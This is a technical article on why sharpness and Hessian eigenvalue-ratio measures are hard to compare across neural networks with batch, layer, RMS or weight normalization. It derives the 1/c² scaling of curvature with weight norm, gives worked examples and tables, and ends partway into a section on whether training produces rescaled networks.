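# Why sharpness and eigenvalue-ratio measures are hard to compare across networks with normalization layers

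## Curvature, flat minima and normalization layers

The sharpness of a trained neural network measures how steeply its error on the training data rises when its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, change slightly. Researchers use sharpness to study why some networks do better than others on new data and to work out how large a step a training algorithm can take before it becomes unstable. Related measures divide one curvature by another to describe how unevenly the error surface curves. Both kinds of measure are hard to interpret in networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside most large modern networks. Normalization makes the output independent of the overall size of many of the weights, but the curvature still depends on that size, so two networks that compute the same function can have very different sharpness. For example, multiplying all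 such weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the curvature in those weights by a factor of a hundred.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Collect all the weights into one long vector $w$. The training loss is the average, over $M$ training examples, of a number $\ell_i(w)$ that records how wrong the network's prediction is on example $i$:

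$$L(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(w).$$

Training is a search for weights with a low loss, but the goal is a low test error, which is the error on examples outside the training set. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error, and a network generalizes well when this gap is small.

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step against it,

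$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice in practice, estimates it from a small random batch. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, write the combined update as

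$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t).$$

Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss gives the same update, since its gradient is $\lambda w$. Here $\|w\|$ is the weight norm, the Euclidean length of the weight vector. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) says the penalty is ostensibly there to prevent overfitting, but argues that it has a different effect in normalized networks.

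Curvature describes how the slope changes. For a single weight $w$ with the parabolic loss $L(w) = \tfrac12 a (w - w^*)^2$, the minimum is at $w^*$, the slope is $a(w-w^*)$, and the second derivative is $a$ everywhere. A large $a$ means a narrow valley. Moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.1 if $a = 20$, but by only 0.005 if $a = 1$.

The Hessian $H = \nabla^2 L(w)$ is the square matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, with $\partial^2 L/\partial w_i \partial w_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Because it is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q$, which it only multiplies by a number, so $Hq = \lambda q$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss along $q$. (The literature also uses $\lambda$ for weight decay.) Near a minimum, the loss therefore looks like a bowl with a separate parabola along each eigenvector. *Gradient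 Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-dimensional bowl whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. Gradient descent on this bowl amounts to two separate one-dimensional problems. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so here it is 21.

### Three forms of sharpness

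Comparing the sharpness of two minima requires reducing the Hessian to a single number. The simplest choice is its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$. This is the raw sharpness when it is computed in the network's ordinary weight coordinates, with no correction for the size of the weights. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean only this quantity. Another choice is the trace, which adds up the curvature in every direction instead of taking only the largest. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) criticize both measures, among others, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

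The remaining form does without derivatives. Perturb the weights by a small vector $\delta$ and see how much the loss goes up. One can ask for the worst case within a ball of radius $\rho$, or for the average over random perturbations:

$$S_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w), \qquad S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2 I)}\, L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

The notation $\mathcal N(0,\rho^2 I)$ means that each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives more general forms of both definitions.

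For small perturbations the ball measures lead back to the Hessian. A Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w+\delta) = L(w) + \nabla L(w)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{smaller terms}.$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the quadratic term matters. Write $\delta_i$ for the component of $\delta$ along the $i$-th eigenvector, and that term becomes $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i\delta_i^2$. In the worst case the whole permitted length $\rho$ goes into the steepest direction. In the average case every component has mean square $\rho^2$, whatever the direction. Hence

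$$S_{\max} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H), \qquad S_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

In a network with $p$ weights, the Gaussian noise has a typical length of about $\rho\sqrt p$, so it is not confined to the ball. Noise drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius $\rho$ would give the trace divided by $p$ instead. A network with one very steep direction and a million flat ones can have a larger top eigenvalue but a smaller trace than another network, so which of the two is sharper can depend on the measure used.

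Worst-case and average-case sharpness also behave differently when training stops short of a minimum. The linear term then dominates the worst case, which becomes roughly $\rho\|\nabla L(w)\|$, a measure of slope. The linear term cancels in the average because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that worst-case sharpness at a small radius therefore captures different properties of the loss depending on how close the weights are to a minimum.

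### Why people measure curvature

Most of the interest in sharpness comes from the conjecture that flat minima generalize better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set it out in the mid-1990s in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays similarly small, and they argued from description length. Specifying weights at the bottom of a narrow valley takes many digits, because a small rounding error would raise the loss, but a few digits are enough in a wide valley. A network that takes fewer bits to describe is simpler under the minimum description length principle, which suggests that simpler networks generalize better.

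Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the argument into a training algorithm. It looked for weights with low error, surrounded by a large box in weight space within which the error stayed tolerable. In ten paired runs on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the lowest achievable error rate, while their method ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. However, the networks were tiny, and the method also switched off superfluous units, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of using fewer units.

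Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues gave the conjecture its modern form in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches often did worse on test data, even when they fitted the training data just as well. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks from five random starting points each, with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but large batches lowered test accuracy on all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

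They then measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution and expressed as a percentage. Each weight $w_i$ could move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, so large weights could move further than small ones. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times sharper. Sampling the loss around them showed that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the whole, and stayed fairly flat in most other directions. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference in sharpness to noise in small-batch gradients, which are rough estimates whose errors push the weights out of narrow basins. Large-batch gradients are too accurate to do this.

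Within each of the six pairs, the sharper network had the lower test accuracy. Across pairs, sharpness and accuracy were much less closely related. On a simple network for recognizing handwritten digits, large batches multiplied sharpness by about 170 and lowered test accuracy by 0.2 points. On a small image classifier with a hundred categories, they multiplied sharpness by about 9 and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Some of that difference surely reflects the difficulty of the tasks, but it is an early hint that a sharpness value means little outside the network that produced it.

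Sharpness may have accompanied the poor test accuracy of large-batch training without causing it. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the shortfall in accuracy to the number of updates, since a larger batch means fewer steps for each pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adapting the number of updates can remove the shortfall completely. Researchers still take seriously the conjecture that flat minima generalize better, partly because of later methods such as sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to have a low loss throughout a small ball around its weights and has often improved test results.

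Curvature also limits the learning rate. On the parabola, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta a$. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the valley is too narrow for the learning rate, so every step overshoots by more than the last and the weights diverge. The direction with the greatest curvature therefore sets the limit, whether or not sharpness is related to generalization. Cohen and colleagues, who study this limit, explicitly make no claim about generalization.

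Researchers measure eigenvalue ratios because they affect how fast gradient descent converges. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, and at that rate progress along the shallowest direction can be very slow. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the effect for a quadratic bowl whose condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, is $\kappa$. At the best fixed learning rate, each step multiplies the error by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, which is about 0.905 for eigenvalues of 20 and 1, and 0.998 when $\kappa$ is 1,000.

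### Normalization layers

Normalization layers entered deep learning as a way to train faster. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported that an image classifier with their new layer reached its earlier accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Write $a_i = w_i^\top x$ for the weighted sum that unit $i$ computes from its inputs $x$, before the nonlinear function. Batch normalization replaces it by

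$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of $a_i$ over the examples in the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction has mean zero and variance one. The scale $\gamma_i$ and the shift $\beta_i$ are learned along with the weights, and they let the network restore whatever mean and spread suit it. It could even undo the normalization altogether, by learning $\gamma_i = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}$ and $\beta_i = \mu_i$. After training, fixed statistics for the whole training set take the place of the batch statistics, so that the prediction for one example no longer depends on which others happen to sit beside it.

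That dependence on the batch is awkward when batches are small or when inputs vary in length, as sentences do. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the formula but changed what the statistics cover. They took the mean and variance over all $n$ units in a layer, for a single example:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i, \qquad \mu=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n a_j, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (a_j-\mu)^2.$$

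All units in the layer share one $\mu$ and one $\sigma$, which are computed separately for each example and in the same way during training and inference.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little. Their version, RMSNorm, only divides:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i}{\operatorname{RMS}(a)}, \qquad \operatorname{RMS}(a)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n a_j^2}.$$

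Current models usually leave out the shift as well. In Zhang and Sennrich's experiments, RMSNorm matched the accuracy of layer normalization and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

Weight normalization leaves the signals alone and acts on the weights directly. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, wrote the weight vector of each unit as

$$w = g\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

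and trained the number $g$ and the vector $v$ in place of $w$. Here $g$ is the learned scale, and the unit's ordinary additive bias serves as the shift. Only the direction of $v$ affects the output.

The choice of normalization layer depends mostly on what the network is for. Batch normalization is standard in convolutional networks for images, such as ResNets. Layer normalization is common in transformers, including those used for language and for images. The original transformer used it (*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, 2025), but newer language models have largely moved to RMSNorm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Mistral, Qwen and Meta's Llama among the models that use RMSNorm. Where layer normalization directly follows a linear layer, *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency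 of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a way to replace it with RMSNorm without changing what the network computes. Salimans and Kingma intended weight normalization for recurrent networks, generative models and reinforcement learning, where noise from batch statistics does the most harm.

Apart from the tiny $\epsilon$, each of these formulas divides by a quantity proportional to the size of the incoming weights, so that size cancels out of the output.

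## Why the function ignores weight scale while the gradient and Hessian do not

When the size of a weight vector $w$ cancels out of a network's output, it also cancels out of the loss, which depends on the weights only through the output:

$$L(cw) = L(w)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) defines a weight vector $w$ as scale-invariant if it satisfies this equation with all the other parameters of the network fixed. The loss then depends only on the direction of $w$, so it is constant along every ray from the origin. Because all these rays meet at the origin, no value there can make the loss continuous unless it is constant everywhere.

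Close to the origin, the rays lie near one another, so a short step sideways crosses many of them and can change the loss a lot. Farther out, a step of the same length barely changes the direction of the weights. Slope and curvature measure change per unit of distance, so both are large when the weights are small.

### The scaling laws

The exact laws need only the chain rule. Differentiate both sides of $L(cw)=L(w)$ with respect to $w$. On the left, the inner function $cw$ contributes a factor $c$:

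$$c\,\nabla L(cw) = \nabla L(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla L(cw) = \frac1c\,\nabla L(w).$$

Here $\nabla L(cw)$ is the gradient at the point $cw$. Differentiating again brings out another factor $c$:

$$c\,\nabla^2 L(cw) = \frac1c\,\nabla^2 L(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla^2 L(cw) = \frac1{c^2}\,\nabla^2 L(w).$$

Every entry of the Hessian changes by the same factor, so every eigenvalue does too, while the eigenvectors stay the same. Lyu and colleagues state the law relative to the unit vector that points along $w$:

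$$\nabla^2 L(w) = \frac{1}{\|w\|^2}\,\nabla^2 L\!\left(\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right).$$

If multiplying all the weights $w$ by the same positive constant leaves the function unchanged, raw sharpness is $1/\|w\|^2$ times a factor that depends only on the direction of $w$. The direction determines the function, so the $1/\|w\|^2$ factor can change sharpness without changing the function.

Two more facts come from the length of $w$. Differentiate $L(cw)=L(w)$ with respect to $c$ instead. The right side doesn't contain $c$, so its derivative is zero, and setting $c=1$ gives

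$$\nabla L(w)^\top w = 0.$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights everywhere, not just at a minimum. A plain gradient step therefore always makes $w$ longer, which affects the effective learning rate during training. Now differentiate this equation with respect to $w$, using the product rule:

$$\nabla^2 L(w)\,w + \nabla L(w) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla^2 L(w)\,w = -\nabla L(w).$$

At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, the Hessian maps $w$ to zero. This makes $w$ an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, so a condition number that included zero eigenvalues would always be infinite.

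Wherever the gradient is nonzero, the Hessian of a scale-invariant loss has at least one negative eigenvalue. At such points the curvature along $w$, $w^\top \nabla^2 L(w)\,w$, is zero but $\nabla^2 L(w)\,w$ is not, which is impossible for a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Training rarely stops at an exact critical point, so some negative curvature in a measured Hessian is not a sign that training went wrong.

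A small gradient is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems because, as Arora and colleagues point out, scaling up the weights shrinks the gradient without lowering the loss.

### An example with two weights

Take the loss

$$L(w_1,w_2) = \frac{w_2^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2}.$$

This is the squared error of a single weight-normalized unit, with learned scale one, on the input $(0,1)$ with target zero. The unit's output is $w_2/\|w\|$, so the loss is the squared sine of the angle between $w$ and the first axis. Every point $(c,0)$ with $c>0$ is a minimum with zero loss, and all these points give the same function.

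The Hessian at $(c,0)$ is

$$\nabla^2L(c,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2/c^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction of $w$, as follows from the general argument. The other eigenvalue, the raw sharpness, is 2 at $c=1$, 200 at $c=0.1$ and 0.02 at $c=10$. The effect of a finite step depends on $c$ in the same way, as the table shows for adding 0.1 to $w_2$ at each of the three minima.

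| $c$ | Raw sharpness | Change in direction | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 45° | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.7° | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.57° | 0.0001 |

At $c=0.1$ the quadratic approximation predicts a loss of $\tfrac12\cdot200\cdot0.1^2 = 1$, twice the true value. The step is as long as the weight vector, so it is not a small perturbation. A fixed perturbation radius can therefore be small relative to the weights of one network and large relative to those of another that computes the same function.

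In the same example, the gradient at $(c,c)$, away from the minimum, is $(-1,1)/(2c)$. It is perpendicular to the weights and halves when $c$ doubles. The Hessian's eigenvalues there are $1/(2c^2)$ and $-1/(2c^2)$.

### Which weights are invariant, and in what groups

How weights group into scale-invariant vectors depends on which signals share a mean and variance. Batch normalization handles each unit separately, so Arora and colleagues treat each unit's incoming weights as a separate scale-invariant vector. In a convolutional network, the same is true of each filter, the small set of weights that a layer slides across the image. One filter's weights can grow tenfold while another's are halved without changing the output. At a critical point, each filter adds its own direction of zero curvature, so a layer with 256 filters has at least 256 such directions.

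Under layer normalization, rescaling a layer's weights leaves the function unchanged only if the whole weight matrix is multiplied by one common factor, as van Laarhoven notes in a footnote. The units share normalization statistics, so enlarging one unit's weights changes the normalized values of the others. RMSNorm has the same restriction. Dividing each row of the weight matrix by its own length would therefore change the function under either method, unlike under batch normalization.

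Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, observe that a bias just before batch normalization has no effect on the output, because subtracting the mean removes it. A bias before layer normalization does affect the output, so rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged only if the bias is rescaled by the same factor.

The learned scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ act after the division, so they are generally not scale-invariant. Networks with rectifiers are an exception, because a rectifier passes a positive factor through and the next normalization layer removes it. Arora and colleagues point out that in these networks, the scales and shifts of any batch normalization layer except the last are scale-invariant when taken together as a single vector.

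An output layer with no normalization after it is not invariant either. In a classifier, doubling its weights doubles every category's score and makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. Theoretical papers often avoid the problem by fixing this layer at its random initial values, which, according to Li and Arora, does not harm performance.

The function a standard ResNet computes does not depend on the scale of most of its weights. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) examines a ResNet in which normalization directly follows every layer except the last, so the function depends only on the scale of the parameters in the last layer and the normalization layers.

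The small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator makes even this slightly inexact. Multiplying $w$ by $c$ multiplies the centered signal by $c$ and its variance by $c^2$, so the normalized value becomes

$$\frac{c\,(a-\mu)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma^2+\epsilon}} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon/c^2}}.$$

Shrinking the weights is thus equivalent to enlarging the constant $\epsilon$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, a common default, shrinking the weights tenfold lowers the normalized value by only 0.05%, a hundredfold by about 5%, and a thousandfold by 70%. The $1/c^2$ law therefore fails for very small weights, and the curvature does not grow without limit. Arora and colleagues restore exact invariance by scaling the constant with $\|w\|^2$, so the denominator becomes $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon\|w\|^2}$.

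### Residual connections and transformers

Residual connections in many networks carry a signal past a group of layers and add it to their output. Rescaling a weight matrix in those layers leaves the function unchanged if normalization acts on the matrix's output before the addition. If the addition comes first, rescaling changes the matrix's contribution relative to the carried signal, and later normalization can only remove the scale of the sum.

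Li and Arora give a mechanical check for a whole network. Multiply every trainable parameter by $c$ and record the power of $c$ that each layer's output carries, its degree. Rectifiers leave the degree alone, and the other components follow these rules:

| Component | Condition on its input | Degree of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Network input | none | 0 |
| Linear or convolutional layer | degree $k$ | $k+1$ |
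| Added bias | degree 1 | 1 |
| Addition of two signals | both of degree $k$ | $k$ |
| Normalization without learned scale and shift | degree $k$ | 0 |
| Normalization with learned scale and shift | degree $k$ | 1 |

If no step violates its condition and the final output has degree 0, the loss is invariant when all the trainable parameters change together.

The rules show why convolutional networks and transformers differ. In a ResNet that normalizes at the start of each block, without learned scales and shifts, the signal entering a block has degree 1. Inside the block, normalization resets the degree to 0 and a convolution raises it to 1, then a second normalization and convolution do the same. The result has the same degree as the signal that entered the block, so the rules allow adding the two.

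A transformer that normalizes before each block computes

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(\operatorname{Norm}(h_\ell)),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running signal, often called the residual stream, and $F_\ell$ is an attention or feed-forward block. The stream starts with degree 1, from the table of vectors that represent the input tokens. Inside an attention block, however, the signal passes through a value matrix and an output matrix with no normalization between them. Even with the attention pattern fixed, the block's output has degree 2, and the addition fails.

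Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list this obstacle among several others in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. The feed-forward blocks of current models multiply two signals together, one of which first passes through a smooth nonlinear function. Unlike a rectifier, this function does not scale its output by the same positive factor as its input. Rescaling the token vectors changes the size of the initial stream relative to what later blocks add to it. Some models also use the same matrix for the token vectors and the output layer, so its scale affects both the input and the output.

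One exact scale symmetry remains if the token and output matrices are separate and the model normalizes the residual stream once more before the output layer. Multiplying every parameter that writes directly into the stream by $c$ scales the whole stream by $c$, and every normalization layer removes the factor. These parameters are the token vectors, any position vectors, and the last matrix and bias of each block. They must all be scaled together, because doubling only one of these matrices changes the function.

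People nevertheless treat transformers as approximately scale-invariant. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, assumes exact invariance for each matrix and calls this a strong idealization. Exact invariance would make the cosine of the angle between each matrix and its gradient zero. Li measured this cosine for 24 matrices of a small language model, and the average was 0.0000 in one run and −0.0003 in another. This is weak evidence, because weights and gradient would look nearly perpendicular even without any symmetry. One of the model's matrices has 384 by 1,536 entries, or about 590,000, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0013 in either direction. Rescaling each matrix and measuring the change in the loss would be a more direct test.

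Some transformer weights are exactly scale-invariant, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Many recent models normalize the queries and keys, the vectors whose products determine how much attention one token pays to another. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* counts the query and key matrices of these models as scale-invariant. If the model normalizes each attention head separately, each head's part of each matrix forms its own scale-invariant group.

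*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) reports that making a whole vision transformer invariant to weight scale required more extensive changes than making a ResNet invariant.

### Batch statistics and stored statistics

Batch normalization has a further trap. Batch statistics change along with the weights, but the stored statistics that replace them after training do not. With a stored mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the unit computes

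$$y = \gamma\,\frac{w^\top x - m}{s}+\beta,$$

which is an ordinary linear function of $w$. Multiplying $w$ alone by $c$ now changes the output. To keep the function the same, one has to replace $(w,m,s)$ by $(cw,cm,cs)$. An experimenter who rescales the filters of a trained network but forgets its stored statistics has changed its predictions, and the resulting sharpness values belong to two different functions.

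If the weights and statistics do change together, the loss satisfies $L(cw;cm,cs)=L(w;m,s)$. Differentiating with respect to $w$, with $m$ and $s$ fixed, gives the same laws as before: the gradient scales as $1/c$ and the Hessian as $1/c^2$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ gives something new:

$$\nabla_w L^\top w + m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} + s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = 0.$$

The last two terms need not cancel, so the gradient need not be perpendicular to $w$. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature along $w$ need not be zero either. With $s$ fixed, lengthening $w$ stretches the unit's output just as increasing $\gamma$ would.

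A unit with a single positive weight $w$ shows the difference between batch and stored statistics. Suppose its inputs have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is half the mean squared error, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. With batch statistics, the output is $x/\sigma$ for any weight, so the curvature is exactly zero. If the unit instead uses statistics stored at the current weight $w_0$, then $m=0$ and $s=w_0\sigma$, and the output is $wx/(w_0\sigma)$. The curvature is then the mean of $x^2/(w_0\sigma)^2$, which equals $1/w_0^2$, so it is nonzero and scales as the $1/c^2$ law predicts.

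Van Laarhoven's formulas for batch normalization hold the mean and standard deviation fixed, as in inference mode, which uses stored statistics. His scaling laws also hold in training mode, but his expressions for the gradient and Hessian omit the terms that come from differentiating the batch statistics. Because of these terms, the same network can have different raw sharpness in the two modes, so a comparison between networks needs to use one mode throughout.

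### When only some of the weights are invariant

Real networks mix invariant and ordinary parameters. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, write the loss as $L(u,v)$, where $u$ contains the scale-invariant weights and $v$ everything else. Multiplying $u$ by $c$ changes the blocks of the Hessian differently:

$$H(cu,v) = \begin{pmatrix} c^{-2}H_{uu} & c^{-1}H_{uv}\\ c^{-1}H_{vu} & H_{vv}\end{pmatrix}.$$

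The blocks on the right are those at the original point $(u,v)$. Each derivative with respect to $u$ contributes one factor $1/c$, and derivatives with respect to $v$ contribute none. The eigenvalues of the full matrix therefore do not follow a single power of $c$, but Li and colleagues prove a lower bound:

$$\lambda_{\max}(H(cu,v)) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c^2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H_{uu}(u,v)).$$

The Hessian's top eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction, including directions that change only the scale-invariant weights $u$. It is therefore at least as large as the top eigenvalue of the block for $u$. If that block has any positive curvature, shrinking $u$ makes the whole network arbitrarily sharp, however many ordinary parameters it has.

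The same argument applies to the directions that change only $v$, so $\lambda_{\max}(H_{vv})$ is also a lower bound, and it does not depend on $c$. At a minimum, where no curvature is negative, the sum of the two bounds is an upper bound. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the top eigenvalues of $H_{uu}$ and $H_{vv}$ at $c=1$,

$$\max\!\left(\frac{a}{c^2},\,b\right) \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}(H(cu,v)) \;\le\; \frac{a}{c^2}+b.$$

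Suppose $a=10$ and $b=50$. The raw sharpness is between 1,000 and 1,050 at $c=0.1$, between 50 and 60 at $c=1$, and still at least 50 at $c=10$. Enlarging the invariant weights reduces the raw sharpness only until the ordinary parameters dominate it.

Li and colleagues tested the bound on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. They multiplied the scale-invariant weights by a range of factors, kept the other parameters fixed and computed the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian for each factor. The eigenvalue rose rapidly as the factor fell, in line with the predicted curve. The bound is already proven for exactly invariant weights, but the test shows that the effect carries over to a standard network, in which the constant $\epsilon$ makes the invariance slightly inexact.

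Which block dominates can change during training. Li and colleagues trained a small batch-normalized network with weight decay on synthetic data. At the start, the invariant block's top eigenvalue was smaller than the other block's, but of the same order of magnitude. By the middle of training, it was far larger and accounted for nearly all of the raw sharpness. Li and colleagues link such growth to sudden spikes in the training loss.

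### The rescaling symmetry of rectifier networks

Networks without normalization have a different symmetry, and the two are easy to confuse because both let sharpness change while the function stays the same. Dinh and colleagues use the fact that a rectifier $\phi$ satisfies $\phi(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\phi(z)$ for $\alpha>0$. In a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and no biases,

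$$\phi(x\,\alpha\theta_1)\,\frac{\theta_2}{\alpha} = \phi(x\,\theta_1)\,\theta_2.$$

Multiplying one layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the next by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. Neither layer is scale-invariant by itself. The Hessian becomes

$$H(\alpha\theta_1,\theta_2/\alpha) = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-2}H_{11} & H_{12}\\ H_{21} & \alpha^{2}H_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rescaling two layers by inverse factors raises the curvature in the layer that shrinks and lowers it in the other. Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there is an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, the scaling factors of all the layers need only multiply to one. Shrinking every layer except the smallest, and enlarging that layer to compensate, therefore makes many eigenvalues large at once. The number of eigenvalues that can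 grow without limit is at least the rank of the Hessian minus the number of weights in the smallest layer.

The symmetry also undermines the older definition of a flat minimum as a large connected region of low error. Dinh and colleagues show that this region has infinite volume around every minimum of such a network, as long as neither layer is entirely zero. All such minima are therefore equally flat by this definition. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can stretch a small box of low-error weights to any volume. If the numbers are equal, rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping copies of the box, all within the same connected region.

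A small example shows how this symmetry differs from the one that normalization creates. For two positive weights and the loss $L=\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, every point with $\theta_1\theta_2=1$ is a minimum, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$. The raw sharpness is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at both $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$. Across these minima it can grow without limit but never falls below 2. In the normalized example the raw sharpness also started at 2, but enlarging the weights tenfold lowered it to 0.02, and enlarging them further brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Dinh and colleagues draw the same contrast for weight normalization, where every minimum has both arbitrarily flat and arbitrarily sharp equivalents.

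A single network can have both symmetries. In a batch-normalized rectifier network, each filter can be rescaled on its own without changing the function. The last normalization layer's scales and shifts feed through a rectifier into an output layer with no normalization after it, so multiplying them by $\alpha$ and dividing the output weights by $\alpha$ also leaves the function unchanged. The value and output matrices of an attention layer have a similar but larger symmetry.

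A correction for one symmetry can fail for the other. Multiplying the raw sharpness by the squared length of the whole weight vector gives 2 at every minimum $(c,0)$ of the normalized example. In the rectifier example, it gives 4 at $(1,1)$ and about 10,000 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so the correction widens the gap between these two points.

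## Comparing trained networks by raw sharpness

Researchers studying generalization often train the same network in several ways, measure the raw sharpness of each result and check whether the flatter ones do better on test data. The scaling laws are a reason to distrust these comparisons, but how much to distrust them depends on which weights training produces.

### What the rescaling argument rules out

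The argument against raw sharpness starts from the premise that generalization depends only on the function a network computes. Training error and test error depend only on the network's predictions and the correct answers, so two networks that make the same prediction for every input have the same generalization gap, whatever their weights.

The other premise is that one function can have almost any raw sharpness. In rectifier networks, the layer rescaling of Dinh and colleagues can raise sharpness without limit. In a normalized network, changing the length of the scale-invariant weights can set sharpness to almost any value above the largest curvature of the loss in the ordinary parameters.

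Raw sharpness alone therefore cannot determine generalization. If each value of raw sharpness corresponded to a single generalization gap, that gap would have to be the same for every value above the floor, because equivalent networks have the same gap whatever their sharpness. All networks would then generalize equally well, which is false. Nor does the flatter of two networks always generalize better. If two normalized networks have different gaps, shrinking the scale-invariant weights of the better one can make it the sharper of the two without changing its gap.

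Rescaling the weights can change raw sharpness without changing the network's predictions, so raw sharpness cannot by itself cause poor generalization, and no law relating the two can hold for all possible weights. Raw sharpness and generalization could still be correlated among the networks that training produces. For example, if every training run ended with about the same weight norm, differences in raw sharpness would reflect differences between functions and might predict test error quite well. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, interpret the result of Dinh and colleagues as refuting the causal claim but leaving open whether raw sharpness is a useful predictor in realistic cases.

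### Whether training produces rescaled networks

Defenders of raw sharpness can reply that the equivalent networks in the argument are contrived, since they are made by rescaling the weights by hand and ordinary training might never produce them.

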